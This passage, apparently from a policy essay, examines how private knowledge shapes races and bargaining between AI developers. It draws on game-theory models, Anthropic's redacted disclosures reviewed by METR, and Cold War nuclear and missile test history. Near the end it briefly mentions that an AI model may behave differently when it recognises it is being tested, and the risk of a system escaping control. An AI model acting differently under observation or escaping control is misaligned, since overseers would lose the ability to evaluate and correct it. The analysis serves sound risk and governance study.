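In the five-round example, three rounds of racing lose the rivals 12 points and then allow a deal that saves the eight they would have lost by racing to the end. If a single programme could produce the same evidence with a total loss of three points, they could have saved 17. Other people may also bear losses that neither rival counts. If each round carried a 1% chance of a disaster in which the rest of the world lost 1,000 points, three rounds would add an expected loss of about 30 points, which is more than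 the 20 the rivals could have saved by never racing.

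## How the leader comes to know what its rivals do not

Before a developer trains a new kind of model, neither it nor its rivals know what the model will be able to do. Afterwards the developer knows a lot about what the model can do, while its rivals may know only that a very large training run took place. Developers can still make a deal when they share the same uncertainty, but now one of them has private information that it may have a reason to misrepresent.

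In the example of the leader and the laggard, the laggard can offer 65 of the 100 points and keep 35 while both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50%. Once the laggard knows that the leader has learned from an experiment whether takeoff will be fast, it does best to offer 50 and risk a race, which leaves it with 25 points on average. The leader gets 80 points by racing if takeoff is fast and 50 by accepting the offer if it is slow, so it still averages 65. The leader therefore gains nothing on average from the experiment, while the laggard loses 10 points because they now race half the time.

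The leader does gain if it can learn in secret. A laggard that thinks the leader is still ignorant will offer 65 points. If the leader has found that takeoff is slow, it accepts and gets 15 points more than it would have settled for. If it has found that takeoff is fast, it refuses and gets 80 by racing. It averages 72.5 points, so the secret is worth 7.5 points, not counting the value of the model it has built.

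### Why an offer can provoke learning

*Learning When to Fight*, by Gibilisco and colleagues, is about this temptation. States often pay for weapons tests, proxy wars or military exercises to find out how strong they are. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to help its leaders judge how aggressive their foreign policy should be.

In the model, neither state A nor state B knows B's strength at first. B can spend resources to learn it. A then makes one final offer without knowing whether B has learned its strength or what B found. B either accepts the offer or goes to war.

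Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points and each would lose 10 by fighting. B's chance of winning could be anything from 35% to 65%, so war is worth between 25 and 55 points to B, and 40 on average. If A thinks B is ignorant, it offers 40, which B is only just willing to accept. This is also when B is most likely to change its mind if it learns more. Half the time, B would find that it is stronger than average and would gain an average of 7.5 points by refusing, so learning is worth 3.75 points. If A offered 45, B would have reason to refuse only a third of the time, for an average gain of 5, and learning would be worth about 1.7. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that, in general in their model, the best offer to an ignorant state gives that state its strongest incentive to learn.

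Their formulas give these results for the example:

| What B pays to learn | Chance that B learns | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.7 points | 100% | 45 | 33% |
| 2.5 points | 93% | 42.8 | 38% |
| 3.5 points | 87% | 40.5 | 42% |
| More than 3.75 points | 0% | 40 | 0% |

As learning becomes more expensive, B does it less often, which by itself would make war less likely. But A then worries less about facing a B that knows it is strong, so A lowers its offer, which raises the chance of war by more than B's reduced learning lowers it. War is most likely when learning is almost too expensive to be worthwhile.

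If B's strength is more uncertain, war can also start by accident, because A wrongly suspects that B knows its own strength. Suppose war could be worth anything from 10 to 70 points to B. If B knows its strength, A does best to offer only 30, because satisfying the strongest types would mean offering too much. When learning takes moderate effort, A sometimes offers 30 and sometimes 40. If B has not learned its strength, it expects 40 from war and refuses 30, although it might have accepted had it known that it was weak.

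The net cost of learning from a training run is often negative for an AI developer, because the run also produces a model it can sell or use. That puts the developer in the table's top row, where it always learns. Moderate costs are more likely for tests with no commercial use, such as giving some research teams fewer chips to see whether chips limit progress.

Gibilisco and colleagues also suggest that a state could publicise its tests while censoring the results. Whether it would want to depends on how uncertain its strength is. In the first example, A would raise its offer from 40 to 45 if it knew that B had learned. In the second, A would cut its offer from 40 to 30, so B would do better to keep the tests secret.

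### When disclosure makes a race more dangerous

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the danger can increase when everyone publishes what they know. In its model, two states compete without bargaining. Each decides how much of its capability to sacrifice for safety, which lowers its performance in the race. The winner uses the technology, and the safety level it chose is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm both states.

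Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which neither state knows even its own capability, races in which each knows only its own, and races in which each knows both. The race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when neither knows anything. A state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, so it is reluctant to try, while a weak state that knows it is weak takes greater risks. Private learning can therefore make a race more dangerous even when the states had no deal for it to undermine.

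Making both states' capabilities public reduces competition when one is far ahead, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful without losing. But if the states discover they are close together, they abandon safety in order to win.

The second effect can be severe. Suppose the better performer always wins, and each state values a rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own. On the model's scale, a leader that is 0.9 or more ahead in capability takes no risk. A leader 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

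If luck matters more, sacrificing a little safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing becomes the more dangerous choice once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. AI could be on either side of that point. Disclosure is most likely to backfire when small leads are decisive and competitors are nearly level. A fast takeoff would make small leads more decisive, and the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level in the autumn of 2026.

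In the model, the danger also rises if both states, not just the winner, run risky tests. When they contribute equally to the danger and neither knows its capability, they choose a safety level up to 45% lower, because each suffers the consequences of the other's carelessness however careful it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa instead hid its nuclear programme and avoided provoking a race. A few chosen cases can't test the model, but the missile boast shows that a false claim can be worse than silence for the state that makes it.

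### Hidden models and restraint

A developer's secrets also make it harder for rivals to agree on a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines this with a model of two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

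In the simplest version, the annual risk of disaster is the same however far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. What the firms do depends on how that risk compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they race. This is the growth in profits that both would give up by slowing to the pace of safety research together.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and always racing is not. This threshold is higher because a firm that slows down alone also lets its rival gain on it.
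- Between the two, they may either race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

If safety research moves at half speed, *α* is 40% a year and *β* is 20%, the thresholds are 10% and 20% a year.

These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer releases it. In this example, a firm that secretly races for a year builds a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress. Its rival starts racing when it finds out but can't go faster than full speed, so it never catches up.

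The longer the firms can hide their models, the more tempting this becomes. If the firms discount the future at 30% a year, the formulas give these limits:

| Annual risk while ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both can keep pace |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay in disclosure, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. A delay also hides more when progress is faster. If development has doubled in speed, keeping a model secret for six months may hide what used to be a year's work.

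In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But a developer that uses an unreleased system for research benefits at once, so cheating is more attractive than the table shows. If the internal use is itself dangerous, the cheating firm also faces the danger sooner, which reduces the appeal.

### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up that AI had brought to the company's research as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested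 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the most important uncertainty. Its readers would have had little reason to think that Anthropic might already have crossed the twofold threshold in its safety policy.

METR learned much more for its November assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, but it could publish only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence that had been most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted evidence, but it said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be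 ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

Mowshowitz points out that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A rival trying to judge whether takeoff will be fast would probably want that analysis more than anything else in the assessment. The rival already knows that Anthropic has sped up, but not what might stop the acceleration.

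Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and it shows why the problem is hard to solve. The company can't publish evidence about what makes AI research faster without also showing competitors how to speed up their own.

Anthropic's knowledge is incomplete too. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Building the systems gave the company better evidence but did not settle the question. Even that advantage may be enough to disrupt a negotiation, since a leader needs only somewhat better evidence than the laggard to know when to hold out for more.

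Outsiders had faced a similar problem with Anthropic's February report, which said that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

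Anthropic has been more open about some other risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. Their review was much lighter, based only on the company's internal report. It may also have contained less that would help a competitor, which would fit Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions.

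### What rivals can find out anyway

Rivals and independent evaluators can test the models a leader releases. Kinniment and colleagues based their November update on public models, though they warned that research-related abilities were becoming harder to measure. Estimates based on released models can come fairly close to those that include internal ones. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7 times its old pace, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. A rival that believed the public figure would have been roughly right about the current pace, even if it couldn't tell whether the acceleration would last.

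Rivals can't tell from released models what a developer is doing with its unreleased ones. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because by then the model may be helping to build its successor. Some models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal system, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release.

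Hiring and chip purchases are easier to see, but they show effort more than results. A company may buy more chips even after a disappointing model, hoping a bigger one will do better. Hiring can still be informative, since one researcher told METR that it was probably the largest factor in Anthropic's speed-up. If so, a rival could explain some of the speed-up by counting new employees, without knowing anything about Anthropic's models. It could learn more by recruiting some of those employees.

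Rivals that copy a released model reduce both the leader's advantage and its secrecy. But they can't easily copy a model they have never been able to query, so the most recent results stay private longest.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that when spies make secrets impossible, both sides know everything. Espionage in practice may be more one-sided. If the laggard steals the leader's results and the leader doesn't notice, the laggard knows what both have found, while the leader wrongly believes it alone has the answer.

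A theft could even prevent a race. Suppose the leader has found that takeoff is fast, and the laggard steals that result but not the methods behind it. The laggard will offer 80 points instead of 50. The leader accepts because that is what it would have got by racing, and the laggard keeps 20 points instead of nothing. Gibilisco and colleagues leave leaks to future work but note that a state that has learned its strength would sometimes benefit from a leak.

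### Can a leader reveal bad news?

If leaks can prevent a race, a leader might do better to reveal its results deliberately. This would work well if the leader could prove its results without revealing anything else. A leader that had found takeoff to be fast would show its evidence, so the laggard would take silence to mean that takeoff was slow. Either way, the laggard would know what to offer.

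Proof is less attractive to the leader if it reveals the leader's methods. Suppose that after seeing proof of a fast takeoff, the laggard agrees to split the 20 points they would save by not racing. The leader gets 90 points instead of 80, so it will provide the proof only if it would lose fewer than 10 points by revealing its methods. A developer that expects no deal has even less reason to provide proof.

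Some findings that would prove a model's capabilities are too dangerous to publish. Suppose an unreleased model discovers a weakness in a cipher that banks use. Publishing the details would help thieves, so a responsible developer would restrict them. But if the developer announces the restriction, rivals still learn that the weakness exists and that an AI system can find it, which may be enough to start them looking.

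A trusted evaluator can confirm some results without passing on the methods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to things they hide from one another: their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about the pace of progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies could make restraint easier by shortening the time before rivals learn about a hidden model.

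Without proof, listeners have to consider what the leader would gain by lying. In the example, the leader wants takeoff to seem fast, so the laggard can believe the leader if it admits that takeoff is slow. But the same company might want progress to seem slow when it talks to a regulator, or to a rival that would race harder if it felt threatened. It usually can't tell the two audiences different things in public. If it claims only modest acceleration, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is admitting the truth or trying to avoid attention.

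A company's admissions of its own mistakes are easier to believe. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The company could expect criticism for this and had no obvious reason to make it up. However, a credible admission of one mistake doesn't show that the company has disclosed all of them.

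A leader's warning that AI itself is becoming dangerous is harder to judge if it comes with a request for everyone to slow down, because a general slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies. The warning would be more convincing if the leader slowed down first and let its rivals catch up a little, since a company that didn't believe its own warning would be reluctant to give up part of its lead. But rivals would need to be able to see the slowdown, and a developer with hidden models can stop releasing new ones while still building them.

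## What nuclear and missile tests settled, and what they could not

A country can't hide an above-ground hydrogen bomb test the way a developer can hide a model, because wind carries the debris around the world and rivals collect it with aircraft. The Cold War therefore provides a long record of rivals answering technical questions through huge experiments that the other side could partly see. Some of the scientists involved also proposed an agreement not to run the experiment at all, so that neither side would learn the answer.

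### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory opened to design the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of such a bomb might start nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the heated air fused quickly enough, they would heat the air around them, and the reaction might spread across the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theoretical work. A test could not safely answer the question, because the test itself might start the reaction.

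Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first explosion. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. Even at that rate, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started".

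At the most dangerous temperatures, the margin was uncomfortably small, with energy losses only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air that much. A further process, left out of the main comparison, would also have drained energy from a very large fireball.

The three physicists only had to show that the air couldn't burn even if every unknown number took its most dangerous value, which is much easier than predicting what the air would do. But a worst-case calculation can be wrong if it leaves out a relevant process. They asked for more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out the danger more firmly in 1979.

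### Trinity

The physicists also needed to know whether the bomb would work. Los Alamos had two designs. One used a gun to fire a piece of uranium into another, and the designers were so confident after testing its parts that its first full explosion was over Hiroshima. The other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The designers had practised squeezing other metals, but only a nuclear explosion could show that all the parts worked together.

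Los Alamos scientists tested the plutonium bomb design in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Guesses of its yield in their betting pool ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The laboratory's theorists expected 5,000 to 10,000 tons, and the result was about 21,000.

Eight days after the Trinity test, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. Stalin already knew much more from his spies. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. The Americans therefore had less private information than they thought. After they destroyed Hiroshima, every government also knew that atomic bombs were possible, which is what a country most wants to know before spending heavily to build one.

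This shared knowledge didn't lead to a deal. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

### A bomb nobody knew how to build

After the Soviet test of 1949, American officials considered rushing to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion and might be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers, a group chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos.

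The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It also reported that no experiment short of a full test would add much to anyone's confidence that a particular design would or would not work, and that more theory would be useful but not decisive. AI developers make much the same claim today.

The committee was half wrong. The plan at the time was to heat one end of a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, so that fusion would spread along it like a flame. Within months of Truman's decision to go ahead in January 1950, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that starting the fusion would take far more tritium, another form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could instead have made about 70 kilograms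 of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Ulam then found that even if the fusion started, it would probably die out.

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, base this account on a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952. They argue that scientists could have done the decisive calculations, and measured in the laboratory how readily deuterium nuclei react, before Truman committed the country to the H-bomb. Richard Garwin, who designed the measurement, suspected that some of his colleagues had preferred optimistic guesses.

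Calculations could rule out one design for a hydrogen bomb but not every possible design. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* concluded that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different method, which uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate container of fusion fuel. A well-informed forecaster would have given the hydrogen bomb poor odds in December 1950 and much better odds by the following spring. Similarly, small experiments may show that one way of training AI has reached its limit without revealing whether researchers are about to find another.

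The United States tested the new method on 1 November 1952, in an explosion called Mike. According to Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997), it released about 10 megatons, the equivalent of 10 million tons of TNT. The device weighed some 80 tons, much of it refrigeration, so no aircraft could have dropped it. The Americans didn't test a practical version until March 1954.

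### A proposal to leave the question open

All the advisers in 1949 hoped that nobody would develop the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test and already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

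Their proposal depended on the claim that only a test could show whether a design worked. If that was true, a country could continue its theoretical work in secret, but to be sure it had a weapon it would have to run a test, which others would notice. A test ban would therefore keep both sides from learning whether their designs worked.

An example shows why the timing mattered. Suppose two countries are equally likely to get the weapon first, if it is possible at all. The first would gain 5 points from a temporary lead before its rival caught up, and the other would lose 35, so each expects to lose 15 points if the weapon is possible. If both think there is a 60% chance that it is, each expects to lose 9 points by racing, and both should prefer a ban that leaves them at zero. Once one country has tested successfully, it expects to gain 5 points by continuing, so it no longer prefers a simple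 ban. Its rival would still concede up to 35 points to stop it, but the two would have to negotiate compensation, and the leader can't unlearn what it has learned.

In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, served with Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA on a panel of disarmament advisers, as the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record. The panel urged the government to postpone the Mike test, and Bush privately made the same case to the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. He believed that a ban on further tests was the only kind of agreement then possible with the Soviet Union, since any violation would be obvious, and that Mike would end the chance of getting one.

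Secrecy made the idea hard to promote. A memorandum in the Truman Library (1952) shows that in September the panel was unsure whether to write a report, partly because someone might leak it. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test to seek a ban.

### Could postponement have worked?

Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had first pressed for a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, thought that waiting for a Soviet test might have left the United States at its enemy's mercy. Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, later compared the two programmes and disagreed. He concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, they would have had time to catch up, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime.

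McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found York's technical argument persuasive but thought any president would have suffered very heavy political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviets had then seemed to succeed. He therefore defended Truman's choice between the two options presented to him, but he complained that nobody had offered Truman a third, a ban on tests that both sides could check from a distance.

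The Soviet test of August 1953 complicates the case for a ban. Soviet designers had surrounded a uranium core with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and an aircraft could carry the device. If they had broken a ban with this test, the Americans would have had no 16-month warning, because the device was already close to a usable weapon. However, it released about 400 kilotons, only about a fifth of it from fusion. The Americans had tested an ordinary atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons in November 1952, so they could have roughly matched that yield without a hydrogen bomb.

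A ban might have kept both countries from building multi-megaton weapons while leaving them to argue about smaller bombs that used some fusion. It would have had a better chance in 1949 than in 1952, when the Soviets had been working on their layered bomb for about four years and would have had to give it up shortly before testing it.

York's argument makes it likely that waiting would have done the United States little military harm. There is much less reason to think that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and Bundy didn't claim he would have. Neither government ever asked the other, though answering that question, unlike the one about the bomb, did not require an explosion.

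### What rivals read in the dust

Bush also wanted to postpone Mike because the Soviets might learn from its fallout how to build the bomb. Compressed fuel produces extremely dense bursts of neutrons, which turn uranium into unusual heavy elements. A skilled laboratory might find these in the debris and work out that the Americans had compressed the fuel. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may have learned the secret this way. Bethe told the pair he thought this was probably true, though he couldn't prove it. He also said British scientists had got the idea from Soviet debris that the Americans shared with them in 1955.

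Soviet documents make the theory look doubtful. In *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) report that Soviet scientists did not collect debris from Mike until March 1953. They measured about half a microcurie of radioactivity, but a thorough isotope analysis needed about 50 microcuries. The first American tests they studied systematically were those of 1954, for which aircraft flew 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China.

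That study showed that the bombs had used fusion. But Kurchatov's team judged them similar to the layered Soviet bomb of 1953, and so missed their most important feature, compression. The team didn't measure the very heavy elements that Bethe thought would reveal it. By the time they wrote the report, in February 1955, Soviet designers had found their own version of the Ulam and Teller method.

Wellerstein and Geist trace that version to a sketch in a Soviet memo from January 1954, which shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like the layered bomb at the other. The sketch suggests that the designers were trying to squeeze their existing bomb harder than ordinary explosives could. Even after developing the new design, they weren't sure that the American bombs used the same principle, which would be strange if they had learned it from American debris.

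Other explanations remain possible. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* compares three. The designers may have returned to a report the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied in 1948, received a hint from another spy, or reached the answer through the physicist Andrei Sakharov's own work. The article favours the last explanation, but its evidence is circumstantial.

The fallout from Mike probably didn't give the Soviets the design. But as York argued, the size of the explosion could have helped them by showing that a much more powerful kind of bomb existed. The Soviets tested theirs on 22 November 1955, limiting it to half its full power, and it released 1.6 megatons.

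The Americans had similar difficulties with Soviet debris, from which they could learn a good deal about the bomb that had exploded but little about the one its builders were planning. After the August 1953 test, Bethe and three other physicists worked out that the bomb had one stage and used enriched uranium, and how much of its energy came from fusion. They also predicted that the design would be hard to enlarge. Soviet designers did struggle to enlarge it, but they eventually had a version ready that they expected to release 1.8 megatons. They cancelled its test because a newer design was better.

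### The reaction nobody had looked for

The practical American version, tested as Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954, used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium that needed no refrigeration. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when neutrons strike it. The designers had treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, which released more tritium and made the bomb much more powerful.

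Clark (2001), in an online post about a book by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended most of the American tests, gives the forecast as 5 megatons if everything went perfectly. The result was about 15. The two earlier American tests had also exceeded their forecasts:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | 5–10 kilotons | About 21 kilotons |
| Mike, 1952 | About 5 megatons | About 10 megatons |
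| Bravo, 1954 | About 5 megatons | About 15 megatons |

These three tests show that designers can understand a device well enough to make it work and still misjudge its power by a factor of two or three. They are too few to show that designers usually underestimate it.

Physicists could have discovered the reaction by firing fast neutrons at a lithium-7 sample in a laboratory, without a 15-megaton explosion. They missed it because they thought they already knew how lithium-7 would behave. Testing a whole system is valuable partly because it can expose a wrong assumption that nobody had thought to check, but finding one this way is dangerous.

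Bravo also changed the bargaining, through public pressure rather than anything the two rivals learned about each other. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the protests that followed put pressure on the nuclear powers to discuss a test ban.

### When a ban moves the tests out of sight

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed, setting off 45 explosions in 65 days. It must have prepared for months while observing the pause. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reports that American scientists studied the fallout, earth tremors, heat, sound and light from the tests and concluded that the Soviets had made great progress. According to Time's *Decision to Test*, Kennedy then demanded that any ban cover preparations as well as explosions. Checking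 for preparations would have required inspectors, because they couldn't be detected from far away as explosions could.

The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to verify a ban there. Both went on testing underground, where each could still detect the other's larger explosions but could no longer collect much debris. Teller later regretted that he hadn't used this loss of information as an argument against the treaty. Disputes over the size of underground explosions lasted for years, and in 1988 the two governments measured a pair of tests together.

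A ban can reduce what rivals know about each other without slowing them down much. The 1963 treaty let each side keep learning about its own weapons but made it harder to learn about the other's. Fermi and Rabi's proposal, by contrast, would have left both sides ignorant about the weapon itself.

### Missiles and the war they could not rehearse

In August 1968 the United States began flight-testing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Supporters of a ban wanted to stop the tests before either side deployed such missiles. Satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose, but radars and ships can track the warheads as they separate in flight, so a flight-test ban would have been much easier to check than a ban on the missiles themselves.

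A ban on missile tests would have limited a country's confidence in its missiles even if it had already run some tests. A planner who wants to be 95% sure that a missile works at least 90% of the time needs 29 successful flights in a row. After ten successes in a row, the planner can be 95% sure only that it works at least about 74% of the time. That may be enough to deter an attack, but it would be a poor basis for launching a surprise attack.

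The two sides discussed limits in 1970, when the American programme was well ahead, and each proposed terms that suited itself. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up. The Americans deployed the missiles that year, and the Soviets followed in the mid-1970s. As with Mike, agreement would have been easiest before the first test.

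Even unlimited flight tests left some doubt about missile accuracy, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. American long-range missiles were usually tested from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics argued that small differences in gravity along the untested route might push every warhead off target in the same direction. Guidance engineers replied that they could measure and correct for such effects. Flight tests could not settle the argument, because testing the wartime route would have meant firing missiles at the Soviet Union.

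An error that appears only on the wartime route could roughly halve a warhead's chance of destroying a missile silo. Suppose half of a missile's warheads land within 200 metres of the target on the test range, and a warhead must land within 300 metres to destroy the silo. Each warhead then has about a 79% chance of success. If the wartime route adds a constant error of 300 metres, that chance falls to about 38%. More flights over the test range would never reveal the error.

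MacKenzie found that the people who made the measurements were often more aware of the measurements' weaknesses than the officials who relied on them. Outsiders who opposed the programme were also doubtful. The most confident people tended to be committed to the missiles but not closely involved in testing them.

Missile defence was harder still to test. Engineers could test an interceptor against a single incoming warhead, but they couldn't test the whole system against a thousand warheads with decoys while nuclear explosions disrupted the radar. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its warhead and failures are independent, about 100 of the thousand get through. If instead the interceptors always work but the radar has a 10% chance of failing, either none get through or all of them do. The average number that get through is the same in both cases, but tests of single interceptors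 couldn't reveal a radar failure that happened only under a full attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless signed a treaty in 1972 that strictly limited missile defences. They didn't have to agree on how well a large system would work, because both could prefer limits either way. Each had reason to fear that the other would build more missiles to overwhelm its defences.

### How AI tests differ

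A large training run leaves no debris for rivals to analyse. They may see the data centre and its power supply, but they can learn little from these about what the model can do, and the same computers can serve ordinary customers. A public release is the closest equivalent to an atmospheric test, since anybody can then examine the model. If an agreement restricted only releases, developers could keep working on internal models, much as the nuclear powers kept testing underground.

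Mike also gave other countries some warning because it was far too heavy to use as a weapon. But a developer can put a trained model to work on research the day training ends, so a rival that detects a forbidden training run after it has finished may already be too late. Inspectors would have to watch the preparations for training, as Kennedy wanted for tests, and that requires much more access than Fermi and Rabi's pledge did.

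Theory and testing are also harder to separate in AI. Under a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, physicists could have continued their calculations without being sure that they had a weapon. AI researchers who work with small models can find methods that improve every larger model. If such methods double what developers can get from the same computing power each year, after three years a training run at a fixed legal limit will achieve what used to take eight times as much computing power. The limit would need to fall over time to keep developers from testing systems as capable as those it first ruled out.

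In other respects AI is easier to test than a missile. A developer can try a coding model on real code every day, whereas no general could try out a nuclear war. But developers face the same problem as the generals on the most important questions, such as whether a model would help them keep control of a system powerful enough to escape it. A test on an isolated network may differ from real use in ways that the testers can't measure, just as a test flight to the Marshall Islands may differ from a wartime flight over the Arctic. Unlike a missile, an AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

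Agreeing not to find something out would be most practical for the very largest training runs. These runs need so many chips and so much electricity for so long that inspectors could check for them at known data centres without learning what anyone's models can do. It would be much harder to check how a company uses a model it has already trained.

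## When an experiment cannot be undone

In 1942, physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had to rely on calculation, because a test that ignited it would have killed everyone. Few experiments are that dangerous, but many have irreversible effects, so a developer has to weigh what it might learn from an experiment against the options it would lose.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

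An experiment with AI can be impossible to undo in at least four ways:

- It causes a lasting loss. If an AI system makes a fatal mistake during surgery, the hospital can stop using it but can't bring the patient back.
- It releases something that nobody can recall. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the internal settings needed to run it, it can't delete other people's copies.
- It creates dependence that grows with use. A school can drop an AI tutor after one term, but it may struggle to do so after ten years, when teachers have built their lessons around it.
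- It leaves nobody to learn from the result, because humanity has died out or permanently lost control to AI.

A smaller experiment limits the harm in some of these cases more than in others. Testing the surgical system on 100 patients instead of 10,000 puts a hundredth as many people at risk. But letting only 100 people download a model's weights does little to limit their spread, since any of those people can share the files.

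Waiting can also cause losses that nobody can undo. If the surgical system would save more patients than it killed, some patients it would have saved will die while the hospital studies it.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

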